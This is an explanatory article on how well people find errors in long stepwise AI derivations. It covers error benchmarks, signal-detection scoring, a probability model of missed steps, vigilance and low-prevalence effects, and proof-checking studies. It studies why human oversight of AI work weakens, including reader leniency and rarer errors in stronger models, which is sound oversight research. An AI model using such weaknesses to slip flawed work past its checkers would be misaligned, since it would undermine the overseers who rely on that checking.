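# Human ability to find errors in long stepwise derivations produced by AI

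## What it means to check a derivation step by step

AI systems that solve mathematical, scientific and quantitative problems usually write out their work as a derivation, a series of steps that leads to a result, in which each step should follow from what came before. A person often has to judge whether the work is right. Teachers check a chatbot's algebra, paid labellers check derivations to produce training data, and mathematicians and physicists check proofs and calculations that a model produces. This checking is part of what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose abilities approach or exceed those of their supervisors. Finding errors in derivations is one of the more measurable parts of that problem, because in mathematics it is usually a matter of fact which step is wrong.

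In most of this research, a step is a unit of text, not of logic. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), an early comparison of ways to train models on grade-school word problems, treats each line as a step. Other projects use paragraphs. Models break their text unevenly, sometimes into fragments and sometimes into long blocks containing several inferences, so the number of steps in a derivation is only a rough guide to how much there is to check.

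The first error is the earliest wrong step. A process error is any wrong or unjustified step, even if the final answer is right. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid.

### A worked example

*ProcessBench* (2024), by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, is a collection of model-written solutions in which experts marked the first error. In one problem, a model was asked to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Here is its solution, slightly condensed.

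1. Cosine repeats every 360°, so adding or subtracting multiples of 360° leaves its value unchanged.
2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(180° − 208°) = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

From there, n = 28 follows immediately, but the correct answer is 152. The first error is in step 3, which omits the minus sign from the identity cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. With the sign restored, cos 208° = −cos 28° = cos 152°.

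The derivation reads well despite its error. Step 3 correctly states that cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the formula for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which would have given 360 − 208 = 152 immediately. The model instead wrote a formula that is true of sine, so a reader may well half-recognise it. The subtraction 180 − 208 = −28 is correct, Step 4 states a textbook fact that holds for every angle, and the final answer is a whole number inside the permitted range. A reader who compares each line with the one before it will encounter only one invalid step, and everything after that step makes the work seem sound.

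A reader can tell that the answer is wrong by substitution, without reading the steps. Cos 28° is about 0.88 and cos 568° is about −0.88, so 28 cannot be the answer. This check does not show where the mistake is. To find it, the reader has to test whether each step follows from the one before, and the quickest way is to try the suspicious identity on a familiar angle. A model that Zheng and colleagues prompted to criticise the solution tried 30° and showed that cos 30° is √3/2, while cos 150° is −√3/2.

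A proof often can't be checked by putting its answer back into the problem, because its last line is the theorem, which the reader knew before starting. Trying particular cases can refute a false theorem, but if the theorem is true, every case will pass even if the argument is broken. Some results can be checked directly, such as a claimed factorisation of a large number or an explicit counterexample, and a physicist can test units and limiting cases. But these checks test only the result, so a reader who wants to know whether the argument holds must still read it.

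### Three tasks that go by the name of checking

Judging the answer means deciding whether the final result is right, using any steps shown only as evidence. In the user study of *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), participants saw mathematics questions with an AI's proposed answer, sometimes with its explanation, and marked the answer correct or incorrect.

Judging the whole derivation means saying whether every step is right. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) puts the definition as a product. Let V(i) be 1 if step i contains no error, given the problem and the steps before it, and 0 otherwise. Then

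correctness of the derivation = V(1) × V(2) × … × V(n).

A single zero makes the product zero, so a fifty-step proof with forty-nine good steps is an incorrect proof.

Locating the first error means naming the earliest wrong step, or saying that there is none. On the four-step cosine solution, a random guess has a one in five chance of being right (four steps, plus "no error"), compared with one in two when judging only whether the solution is correct. The task also exposes correct rejections made for the wrong reason, such as objecting to step 4 of the cosine solution.

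How much these tasks differ depends on whether the answer is easy to check. When it is not, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. They expected more complex domains to lack easy-to-check answers. When the answer is easy to check, the remaining risk is that faulty reasoning led to a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues therefore measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer separately from the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Software can filter out the wrong answers in their data, but human readers had to find the wrong steps.

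### Why the first error gets special treatment

Once a derivation has gone wrong, it is unclear what "correct" should mean for the steps that follow. Zheng and colleagues give the case of a step that finds x = 2 when x is 3. The algebra after it may obey every rule and still operate on the wrong number. Researchers have settled the matter in incompatible ways:

- *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, counts a step as incorrect if it rests on an earlier error. The labelling prompt in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same rule.
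- *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) makes building on a wrong intermediate result a separate kind of error.
- *BioPRM* (2026), which concerns laboratory protocols in biology, takes the opposite view: an error upstream does not automatically make unchanged later steps wrong.

Step 4 of the cosine solution is therefore wrong under one convention and right under another, so any count of the wrong steps a reader caught depends on the convention. The position of the first error is the same under both, so it is safer to ask readers for that.

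An error can be hard to locate because it does not always become visible where it enters the derivation. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe steps that look acceptable given everything before them and fail only when later steps rely on them. A checker who reads forward and stops at the first suspicious line may therefore miss the original error and blame one of its consequences. The paper is about automated verification, but the point also applies to people, at least those who check each line by asking whether it seems reasonable. Someone who demanded a full justification for every inference would usually catch the original error, but few readers of a long text do this throughout.

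Studies also define errors differently. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Lightman and colleagues included a neutral label, alongside positive and negative, for steps that are technically valid but subtly misleading or unhelpful. If a study requires annotators to label such steps "right" or "wrong", some will disagree even though they noticed the same problems.

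### Kinds of wrong step

Zheng and colleagues asked their annotators to look for four broad kinds of error, and most other lists rearrange or extend these four.

- Calculation: the arithmetic or algebra is wrong, as in 568 − 360 = 218.
- Invalid inference: the conclusion does not follow. Every multiple of 6 is even, but it does not follow that an even number is a multiple of 6.
- Misused concept: the step applies an idea where it does not hold, for instance by concluding that an infinite sum converges because its terms shrink to zero.
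- Missing justification: the step omits a condition or an argument that the result needs, as when someone divides both sides of an equation by x without ruling out x = 0.

A reader can find a wrong sum by redoing it, but to find a missing justification, the reader has to notice that something is absent, because the error leaves no false statement on the page. How much a derivation must justify also depends partly on its audience. *VersaPRM* (2025) goes furthest, classing a step as bad if poor explanation makes it laborious to confirm, even when the step is true.

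Newer lists add errors that come before or after the reasoning itself. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) has separate entries for misreading the question, translating it into the wrong equations, and failing to discard solutions that the problem excludes. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) separates false premises from false rules. All of these sort errors by form. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) draws on research on students and sorts mostly by whether the cause is a careless slip, a gap in knowledge, or a misconception. However, a reader can rarely tell the cause from the written solution. The missing minus sign in the cosine solution could come from a slip or a false belief about cosine. Even its form is debatable, since it is both a wrong formula and a lost sign. Zheng and colleagues did not ask their experts to record the kind of error, because they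 judged consistent sorting intractable.

### What the reader is looking at

Four sorts of text can accompany an AI's answer, and results for one do not automatically hold for another.

A polished solution is a finished explanation written for a reader, like the cosine solution above. A reasoning trace is the raw text a model produces before it answers, including its false starts and changes of mind. A summary is a shortened account of that trace. A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer, possibly by a different model from the one that solved the problem. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) generated traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations for the same set of answers. DeepSeek R1 produced the traces, a second model summarised them, and a third wrote arguments for R1's answers. They note that OpenAI,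 Google and Anthropic show users something like the summary and withhold the trace itself.

What counts as an error depends on the kind of text being checked. A false line in a polished solution is an error, but in a trace the model may repair it a page later. The checking instructions in *OPV* (2025), a project on verifying long traces, treat a step as correct if a later revision soundly fixes it, so the first error is the earliest one that is never soundly fixed. A reader of a trace therefore has to track which claims have been revised. A summary or post-hoc explanation can be free of errors even when the work behind the answer was flawed, or contain errors when that work was sound.

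### Scoring a checker

When a reader marks each derivation in a set as right or wrong, the hit rate is the share of wrong derivations marked wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right derivations marked wrong. Both are needed to judge how well the reader finds errors, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by marking every derivation wrong.

The table compares three readers on three invented sets of 1,000 derivations. One reads carefully but makes mistakes, with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20% on every set. The other two do not read the derivations at all.

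| Set | Reader | Wrong ones marked wrong | Right ones marked wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 wrong, 500 right | Careful | 350 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 75.0% |
| 500 wrong, 500 right | Accepts everything | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 50.0% |
| 50 wrong, 950 right | Careful | 35 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 79.5% |
| 50 wrong, 950 right | Accepts everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95.0% |
| 900 wrong, 100 right | Careful | 630 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 71.0% |
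| 900 wrong, 100 right | Rejects everything | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 90.0% |

Accuracy is an average of a reader's success rates at accepting correct items and rejecting wrong ones, weighted by how many of each the set contains. When errors are rare, a reader who accepts everything can therefore score more than fifteen points higher than a careful reader, despite finding no errors. Rejecting everything scores higher when errors are common. Experimenters choose the mixture. Lightman and colleagues deliberately sent their labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, because these were the most useful for training their model. Palod and colleagues set the share of wrong answers at half.

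False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, also depends on the mixture. For the careful reader it is about 2% in the set with few errors (15 of 775 accepted) and 77% in the set with many (270 of 350). Zheng and colleagues use a common remedy for the accuracy problem, which is to score wrong and right items separately and take the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. On this measure, the careful reader gets about 75% on all three sets, and both non-readers get zero.

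Hit and false-alarm rates still mix two things. One is sensitivity, how well the reader tells right from wrong. The other is response bias, a leaning towards accepting or rejecting whatever is on the page. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard way to separate them, which psychologists first developed for faint sounds and lights. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to people who oversee AI outputs. The theory supposes that each derivation gives the reader some degree of suspicion, higher on average for wrong ones, though the two ranges overlap. The reader rejects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and bias is where the threshold sits. In symbols,

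d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means no ability to discriminate. A positive c here means a leaning towards accepting, and a negative c a leaning towards rejecting. The careful reader has a d′ of about 1.37 and a c of about 0.16. In Stanislaw and Todorov's own illustration d′ is 2 and c is −0.5, which yields a hit rate of 93% at the price of a 31% false-alarm rate. Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other, and only greater sensitivity improves both. The measures assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong items, and plain yes-or-no verdicts cannot test that assumption.

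Separating skill from threshold matters in practice. In the 1940s, radiologists found that they read the same X-rays differently, partly because they had different thresholds rather than different skill. Palod and colleagues' figures contain a similar case. Readers who saw the reasoning trace and readers who saw arguments for and against the answer were equally accurate, at 60.4%. Those with the trace accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, while those with the two-sided arguments accepted 67.7% and 46.9%. Palod and colleagues credit only the two-sided arguments with a real gain in discrimination. However, the formulas above give a d′ of roughly 0.57 for the trace and 0.54 for the two-sided arguments, a negligible difference with 25 participants in each group. The two groups differ in c, which is about 0.39 for the trace and 0.19 for the two-sided arguments, meaning that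 readers with the trace were more willing to accept an answer.

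## How missed errors add up over a long derivation

A long derivation gives a reader many separate chances to miss something, and a simple probability model shows how those chances add up.

Suppose that a derivation has n steps and that each step is wrong with probability e. A reader catches a wrong step with probability h, the hit rate per step, and never objects to a correct one. Suppose also that what happens at one step has no influence on any other. The derivation is sound if all n steps are right, so

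P(sound) = (1 − e)^n.

A step gets past the reader unless it is wrong and the reader catches it, which has probability eh. The derivation passes if every step gets past, so

P(passes) = (1 − eh)^n.

Every sound derivation passes. The flawed share of those that pass, which is the reader's false trust, is therefore

1 − ((1 − e)/(1 − eh))^n.

If each step has a 1% chance of error, about 63% of 100-step derivations contain at least one error. A reader with a hit rate of 0.8 passes about 45% of all the derivations, and 18% of those passed are flawed. A reader with a hit rate of 0.4 passes 67%, and about 45% of those are flawed. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths at the same error rate.

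| Steps | Contain an error | Pass (h = 0.8) | Flawed share of these | Pass (h = 0.4) | Flawed share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 92% | 2% | 96% | 6% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 6% | 89% | 17% |
| 100 | 63% | 45% | 18% | 67% | 45% |
| 300 | 95% | 9% | 45% | 30% | 84% |

When e is small, the flawed share is close to 1 − exp(−ne(1 − h)). Here ne(1 − h) is the average number of wrong steps the reader misses per derivation, so tripling the length raises the flawed share as much as tripling the miss rate. For example, 300 steps at a hit rate of 0.8 and 100 steps at 0.4 both give a flawed share of 45%. To keep the flawed share under 5% at 100 steps, the reader would have to catch about 95% of wrong steps.

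*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) traces the worry that errors add up over a long proof to David Hume. In the paper's own example, if each step has a 0.1% chance of failing, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely to have failed than not.

### What false alarms do

Real readers also object to correct steps. If a reader does so 1% of the time, the chance of reading 100 correct steps without a false alarm is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the reader flags something in 63% of sound derivations. At a hit rate of 0.8, these false alarms reduce the share of all derivations that pass from 45% to 16%. Many sound derivations are rejected, yet about 18% of those that pass are still flawed, the same share as without false alarms.

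A reader can raise fewer false alarms by objecting less readily. A hit rate of 80% with a false-alarm rate of 1% corresponds to a d′ of about 3.2. If the reader keeps the same d′ but raises the threshold for objecting until the hit rate is 40%, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.03% per step. The reader then flags only about 3% of sound derivations, but the share of accepted derivations that are flawed is back to 45%. Longer derivations therefore give a reader a reason to become more lenient, even with no loss of skill or attention.

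### Where the steps are not independent

Errors cluster, so the average error rate per step doesn't determine how many derivations are sound. If a tenth of 100-step derivations had ten wrong steps each and the rest had none, 1% of all steps would be wrong, but 90% of the derivations would be sound. A reader might easily catch at least one of ten errors, but will probably miss them all if they come from one misconception that the reader shares. How likely the model is to get a step wrong also depends on the step's context. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.2 wrote an invalid inference inside a proof, then rejected the same inference and rated it a trivial error when asked about it separately.

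False alarms also cluster. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a software tool that marks errors in a model's reasoning. In one sample, the tool wrongly rejected an early statement about sums of consecutive integers and then flagged a run of 18 steps. Across the evaluation, 44% of its false alarms followed from an earlier wrong rejection in this way. A person who misreads an early definition could plausibly go wrong in the same way. If so, the false alarms would be concentrated in fewer derivations, and the 63% figure above would be too high.

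Not every wrong step ruins the result. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators examined records of AI agents working through long tasks and sorted the less serious errors into those the agent repaired, those it later relied on, and those that stayed in place without consequence. The model also treats each step as simply right or wrong. These annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for more than two labellers) of only 0.54 on which steps were wrong, although agent logs involve many judgment calls that a line of algebra does not.

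Many proofs aren't chains, and this is the most serious departure from the model. Viteri and DeDeo point out that a proof usually returns to the same claims from different places, so a claim can have several lines of support. A single chain of 100 steps with a 1% error rate fails 63% of the time. If two independent arguments of 50 steps each establish the same claim, both fail only about 16% of the time. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) uses Bayesian reasoning to reach the similar conclusion that each further path to a claim raises the probability that the claim is true.

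Viteri and DeDeo applied a model of belief to 48 proofs written with the proof assistant Coq and to four human texts. At a 1% error rate per step, the modelled confidence in the final theorem was above 99.9% for Euclid's geometry and about 94% for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. These figures describe how confident a reasoner would become, and Viteri and DeDeo say that the same mechanism can support false beliefs. In the model, a plausible conclusion also raises confidence in the steps that lead to it, which can mislead someone checking an unfamiliar AI derivation as well as reassure them. The mechanism needs a network of claims and doesn't operate in linear chains, such as many quantitative solutions.

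### Definitions from far back

So far h has been the same at every step. It could fall as the derivation goes on, most obviously because readers forget earlier steps. Suppose step 4 defines f(n) as the number of non-empty subsets of a set with n elements, and step 70 uses f(n) = 2^n instead of the correct 2^n − 1. Step 70 looks right on its own, so a reader who has forgotten the word "non-empty" will accept it. The reader can go back and check the definition, but will only do so if they suspect an error.

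There is little direct evidence on this. For *ARBOR* (2026), annotators judged whether a model had abandoned a line of reasoning that was still workable. In 11 cases they could not decide from the text. When the researchers showed them how the abandoned branch had developed, together with a program's verdict on it, the annotators settled 9 of the 11. They may have needed the earlier context to decide, but they agreed with the program's verdict in 7 of the 9 cases, so they may simply have followed it.

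### Time on task

Attention could also fade over a long derivation. Psychologists call the fall in detection as a monitoring task goes on the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth began studying it in 1943, when the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. His observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported occasional double jumps, which came about 12 times per half-hour (Gizmodo, *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*). Over a two-hour watch, detection dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more gradually afterwards (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). A half-hour break or a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline, but urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

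Later reviews disagree about how large the decline is and what causes it. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. For stationary signals, he found a small decline, almost all of it within about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger declines with moving signals to eye fatigue. He also concluded that no study fully met his methodological criteria, and that complex displays tended to produce a smaller decline than simple ones.

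Much of the argument since then has been about whether observers lose sensitivity or become more reluctant to report. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues of 42 studies with 138 conditions, which found an average fall in sensitivity of 0.71, in units of the variation within each study. Thomson and colleagues later objected that observers in many modern vigilance tasks make almost no false alarms. When such an observer grows more reluctant to report, hits fall but false alarms can hardly fall further, so sensitivity appears to drop in the calculation even though it hasn't. Lapses of attention can produce a similar false result. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artefacts of this kind, but not that all are.

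In the 1970s Parasuraman compared tasks in which observers could judge each signal by itself with tasks in which they had to compare it with a remembered standard. Sensitivity fell over 45 minutes only when observers had to remember the standard and sounds came quickly, at 30 a minute. See and colleagues later found declines in both kinds of task, so Parasuraman's result may not mean that a reader who must remember earlier definitions is more prone to this decline. In 1971 Broadbent found that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. A wrong step in a derivation stays on the page, and the reader can go back to it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly contrasts vigilance experiments, in which signals vanish, with medical screening, in which images remain until the expert moves on.

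### Does the decline appear in skilled work?

The largest study of professionals, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no change in the cancer detection rate as experts read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. It used English screening records in which 360 experts read mammograms from about 1.07 million women, with two experts examining each woman's images. Over these long sessions, the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In part of the data, the two experts had read the same batch in opposite orders and both showed the same trend, so differences between the women can't explain the trend.

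Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts' thresholds rose during a session. At first the experts recalled many women with minimal signs of cancer, so a stricter threshold removed false alarms and led to few extra missed cancers. They also discuss a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and about 610,000 women, in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and detected cancers fell by 5%. A shift in threshold could explain both studies' results, because the number of extra cancers missed would depend on where the readers' thresholds started.

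Other field evidence is sparse and conflicting. One radar study, a wartime report, found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes. The other, which mixed simulated targets into live air traffic, found none in 16 operators. Airport screeners who worked for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

Experienced mathematicians may still tire when reading a long proof. The mammography experts chose their own breaks, and each case was separate and typically took about 36 seconds. They also seem able to form a useful impression of an image at first glance, which may be why reading faster hurt their performance so little. A missing condition at step 70 of a derivation isn't visible at a glance, and a reader who speeds up may be skipping the inferences that need checking.

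### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which observers searched simulated baggage for dangerous items. When the researchers cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1%, the observers' miss rate rose four-fold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives typical miss rates of about 10% when targets are common and 30–40% or more when they are rare. In the model above, with 100 steps and a 1% error rate, increasing the miss rate from 10% to 40% would raise the flawed share of accepted derivations from about 10% to 33%.

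Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers became much more inclined to answer "no target" (a standardised difference of 1.8), but their sensitivity did not reliably change (0.13, confidence interval includes zero). The usual explanation is that observers demand more evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give another explanation in the title of their 60-person experiment, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. The difference matters for derivations because asking readers to list every doubt may help those who are too cautious about reporting errors, but not those who formed no doubts because their minds wandered.

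The evidence that professionals are also affected is stronger for the low-prevalence effect than for the vigilance decrement. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. They did find signs that small studies with large effects were more likely to be published, so the true shift may be smaller than 1.8. The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare targets, though they also increased false alarms.

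The shift was larger when observers learned after each trial whether they had been right. In some tasks, such as matching unfamiliar faces and identifying cancerous blood cells, it disappeared without this feedback. These tasks are arguably closer to judging a step than searching a cluttered image is. People who check AI derivations rarely learn right away whether everything they accepted was correct. They often learn that an objection was mistaken, because someone shows them why the step is fine, but they may never learn that they missed an error. In a mammography experiment by Kunar and colleagues, feedback that exaggerated misses made observers too ready to report cancer. Feedback mostly about mistaken objections might make readers less ready to report errors, though no known experiment has tested this with derivations.

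### Why better models may be harder to check

As models improve, errors become rarer, and the low-prevalence effect should then lead readers to miss a larger share of them. If the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, the share of 100-step derivations with an error falls from 63% to about 10%, so most derivations a reader checks no longer contain one. The share of objections that are false alarms also rises. With a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a reader raises about five false objections for every four true ones at the higher error rate, and about twelve for every true one at the lower rate. A reader who finds that most of their objections are wrong has good reason to stop raising them.

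With the better model, accepted work still improves if derivations stay the same length. Even if the reader's hit rate fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the flawed share of accepted derivations would drop from 18% to about 6%. If the reader caught nothing, the share would be only about 10%. The gain disappears if people use the better model for longer problems. At 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, 63% of derivations again contain an error, and 45% of those accepted by a reader with a hit rate of 0.4 are flawed. The calculation also assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to see. If training removes the obvious ones first, the hit rate would fall even for a reader whose attention and threshold had not changed.

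It isn't clear whether readers respond to how often individual steps are wrong or how often whole derivations contain an error. If 1% of steps are wrong, wrong steps are as rare as targets in the hardest baggage-screening experiments, but flawed derivations are common. If readers base their expectations on individual steps, the low-prevalence effect may already be at full strength, and more accurate models would increase it only slightly.

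### The missing experiment

No known experiment measures how people's ability to find errors in long AI derivations or proofs varies with where the error is or how long they have been reading. Existing labelling projects can't easily fill this gap because they are designed to avoid long, unguided reading. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) used automatic methods to select long reasoning texts that probably contained errors, then had annotators judge them one section at a time. *SearchAuditor* (2026) describes unguided reading from end to end as too slow for its failed agent records, which averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens (word fragments), so a language model first proposed where the errors might be and a single annotator then checked each record.

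A useful experiment would begin with long derivations that experts or proof software had already confirmed, and plant a single error in some of them. Most long proofs contain lemmas that do not depend on one another, so researchers could reorder these to put the same error near the beginning for some readers and near the end for others. To separate the effects of memory from those of fatigue, they could also repeat a definition beside the step that needs it or leave it sixty steps back. Some groups would see errors in half of the derivations and others in one in twenty, with and without feedback. Readers would have to mark every step they doubted, so that the researchers could count false alarms as well as errors found.

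Such a study may be hard to find because it would be expensive to run. To detect a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 60% with the usual statistical power, researchers would need about 80 readings of flawed derivations in each condition. If only one derivation in twenty contains an error, each condition would need about 1,600 readings in total, all by people qualified to follow the mathematics.

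## How well people check human-written proofs, papers and spreadsheets

Studies of how people check human-written mathematics give a baseline for judging how people check AI work. Most of the proof studies use arguments of about ten lines or fewer, so they mainly show whether readers can spot a flaw when memory and fatigue hardly matter.

### Four arguments about multiples of three

For *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight American undergraduates who were taking a first course in writing proofs. Each student judged four arguments for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. Students who took the course earlier had written the arguments for a take-home test. One is a valid proof, and the other three fail in different ways.

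- The muddled argument splits the problem into odd and even cases, which have nothing to do with multiples of 3. It makes several algebra mistakes and never justifies its conclusion.
- The argument with a gap writes n × n = 3x and immediately concludes that 3 divides n. This is true because 3 is prime, but the argument gives no reason.
- The circular argument starts by writing n as 3m, which assumes what it is supposed to prove.

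On first reading, 15 of the 32 verdicts were right, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". By the end of the interview, when students had to decide, 26 of 32 were right. Selden and Selden say that the students at first did about as well as chance, but they count every "unsure" as a failure. Of the 23 definite verdicts, 15 were correct. Whenever students gave a wrong verdict, on first reading or at the end, they had accepted a flawed argument.

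It isn't clear why the students improved. The interviewer, who was also their instructor, never revealed which arguments were valid, but she asked questions and explained conventions, and the students read everything twice. One student called the circular argument a proof, answered a few questions about it, sat in silence for thirty seconds and then changed her mind. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the questions from that of a second reading.

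In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock showed the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at a British university. The table gives how many readers in each study rejected each shared argument.

| Argument | Selden and Selden: students, first reading (of 8) | Same students, final verdict (of 8) | Inglis and Alcock: students (of 18) | Mathematicians (of 12) |
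|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Valid | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| With a gap | 4 | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| Circular | 2 | 7 | 7 | 12 |

Inglis and Alcock count the muddled argument, the circular argument and one of the two arguments they added as clearly mistaken. The mathematicians rejected these three in all 36 judgments, and the students rejected them in 26 of 54 (48%). The students also rejected the valid proof 39% of the time, so they could barely tell it from the clearly flawed ones.

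The mathematicians' perfect score comes from a small sample. Readers with a true hit rate of 92% would get 36 out of 36 about one time in twenty, even if every judgment were independent. Five of the twelve mathematicians also rejected the argument that Selden and Selden regard as valid. Inglis and Alcock consider its validity debatable and do not count those rejections as mistakes. One mathematician complained that the author had most of the ingredients for a proof but had not put them in the right order or explained them. This reader may have understood the mathematics but applied a strict standard.

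### Looking for the missing reason

Mathematicians call a line in a proof justified when a fact or rule lets them infer it from what came before. Researchers who study how people read proofs call that fact or rule a warrant. Authors often leave warrants out, so a reader has to notice that a line needs one, work out which one the author had in mind, and decide whether it is true.

One of the arguments that Inglis and Alcock added shows why this matters. It is presented as a proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Here is a slightly condensed version.

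1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, p₁ to pₙ.
2. Let a be the product of all of them, plus 4. Then a also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.
3. Every number that leaves a remainder of 1 is divisible by a prime that leaves a remainder of 1.
4. None of the primes on the list divides a, because each divides the product but not 4.
5. This contradicts step 3.

The theorem is true and the algebra is correct, but step 3 is false. For example, 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. Checking the calculations will not reveal the error, but a reader who asks why step 3 should hold may notice that two factors with remainder 3 multiply to give a number with remainder 1. All 12 mathematicians rejected the argument, compared with 10 of the 18 students.

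Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of students and mathematicians as they read. The two groups' total reading times did not differ significantly, and they spent similar time on formulas, about 370 seconds for the students and 349 for the mathematicians. But the mathematicians spent longer on the words between the formulas, where most of the logic is. Formulas took up 55% of the students' reading time and 45% of the mathematicians'.

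The mathematicians also moved between lines more often than the students, about 79 times per proof compared with 53. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. For the primes argument, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers looked at a line, went back to the one before and then returned. Mathematicians made 14.9 more of these movements on steps that needed an unstated warrant than on steps that did not, such as definitions. Students made 5.0 more.

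This fits the idea that experts search for warrants, but the evidence is limited. The comparison comes from one short argument, and the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant. Eye movements also don't show what people were thinking. The mathematicians knew more number theory, so they might have thought of 9 as a counterexample even if they had read the page the same way as the students. Both groups looked back more often where a warrant was needed, which suggests that the students had some sense of where to look but put less effort into looking.

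### What students check instead

The students in Selden and Selden's interviews mostly found local errors. One line of the muddled argument contains four mistakes, including the use of the same letter for two different numbers. These mistakes don't affect the next line, which only repeats an earlier assumption. Most students spent considerable time trying to decipher the faulty line and did not seem to notice that it was irrelevant. Students rarely commented on the structure of an argument. Only two recognised that the circular argument proved the converse (if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n²), and they were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves beforehand.

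Students also relied on whether an argument made sense to them. One wrote that the circular argument was "the easiest for me to understand" and judged it a proof. Its algebra is easy to follow, but that was little evidence that its starting point was valid. A well-written AI derivation could mislead a reader in the same way.

One of the main findings about mathematics students, according to Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), is that they have difficulty telling valid proofs from flawed arguments. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an experiment in which Weber and Alcock gave 13 mathematics students a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six (46%) rejected it, but only two (15%) gave a legitimate mathematical reason. Weber also cites Martin and Harel's finding that trainee primary school teachers would accept flawed arguments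 in a traditional two-column layout and reject valid ones written as paragraphs.

### How mathematicians check a step

Weber asked eight mathematicians, none of them specialists in number theory, to think aloud as they judged the four arguments about multiples of 3 and then some harder ones, also in number theory. Seven usually began by identifying the kind of proof, for instance by noticing that the first line assumed the opposite of the conclusion, and then went through it line by line. One mathematician rejected the circular argument as soon as he saw that it assumed its conclusion.

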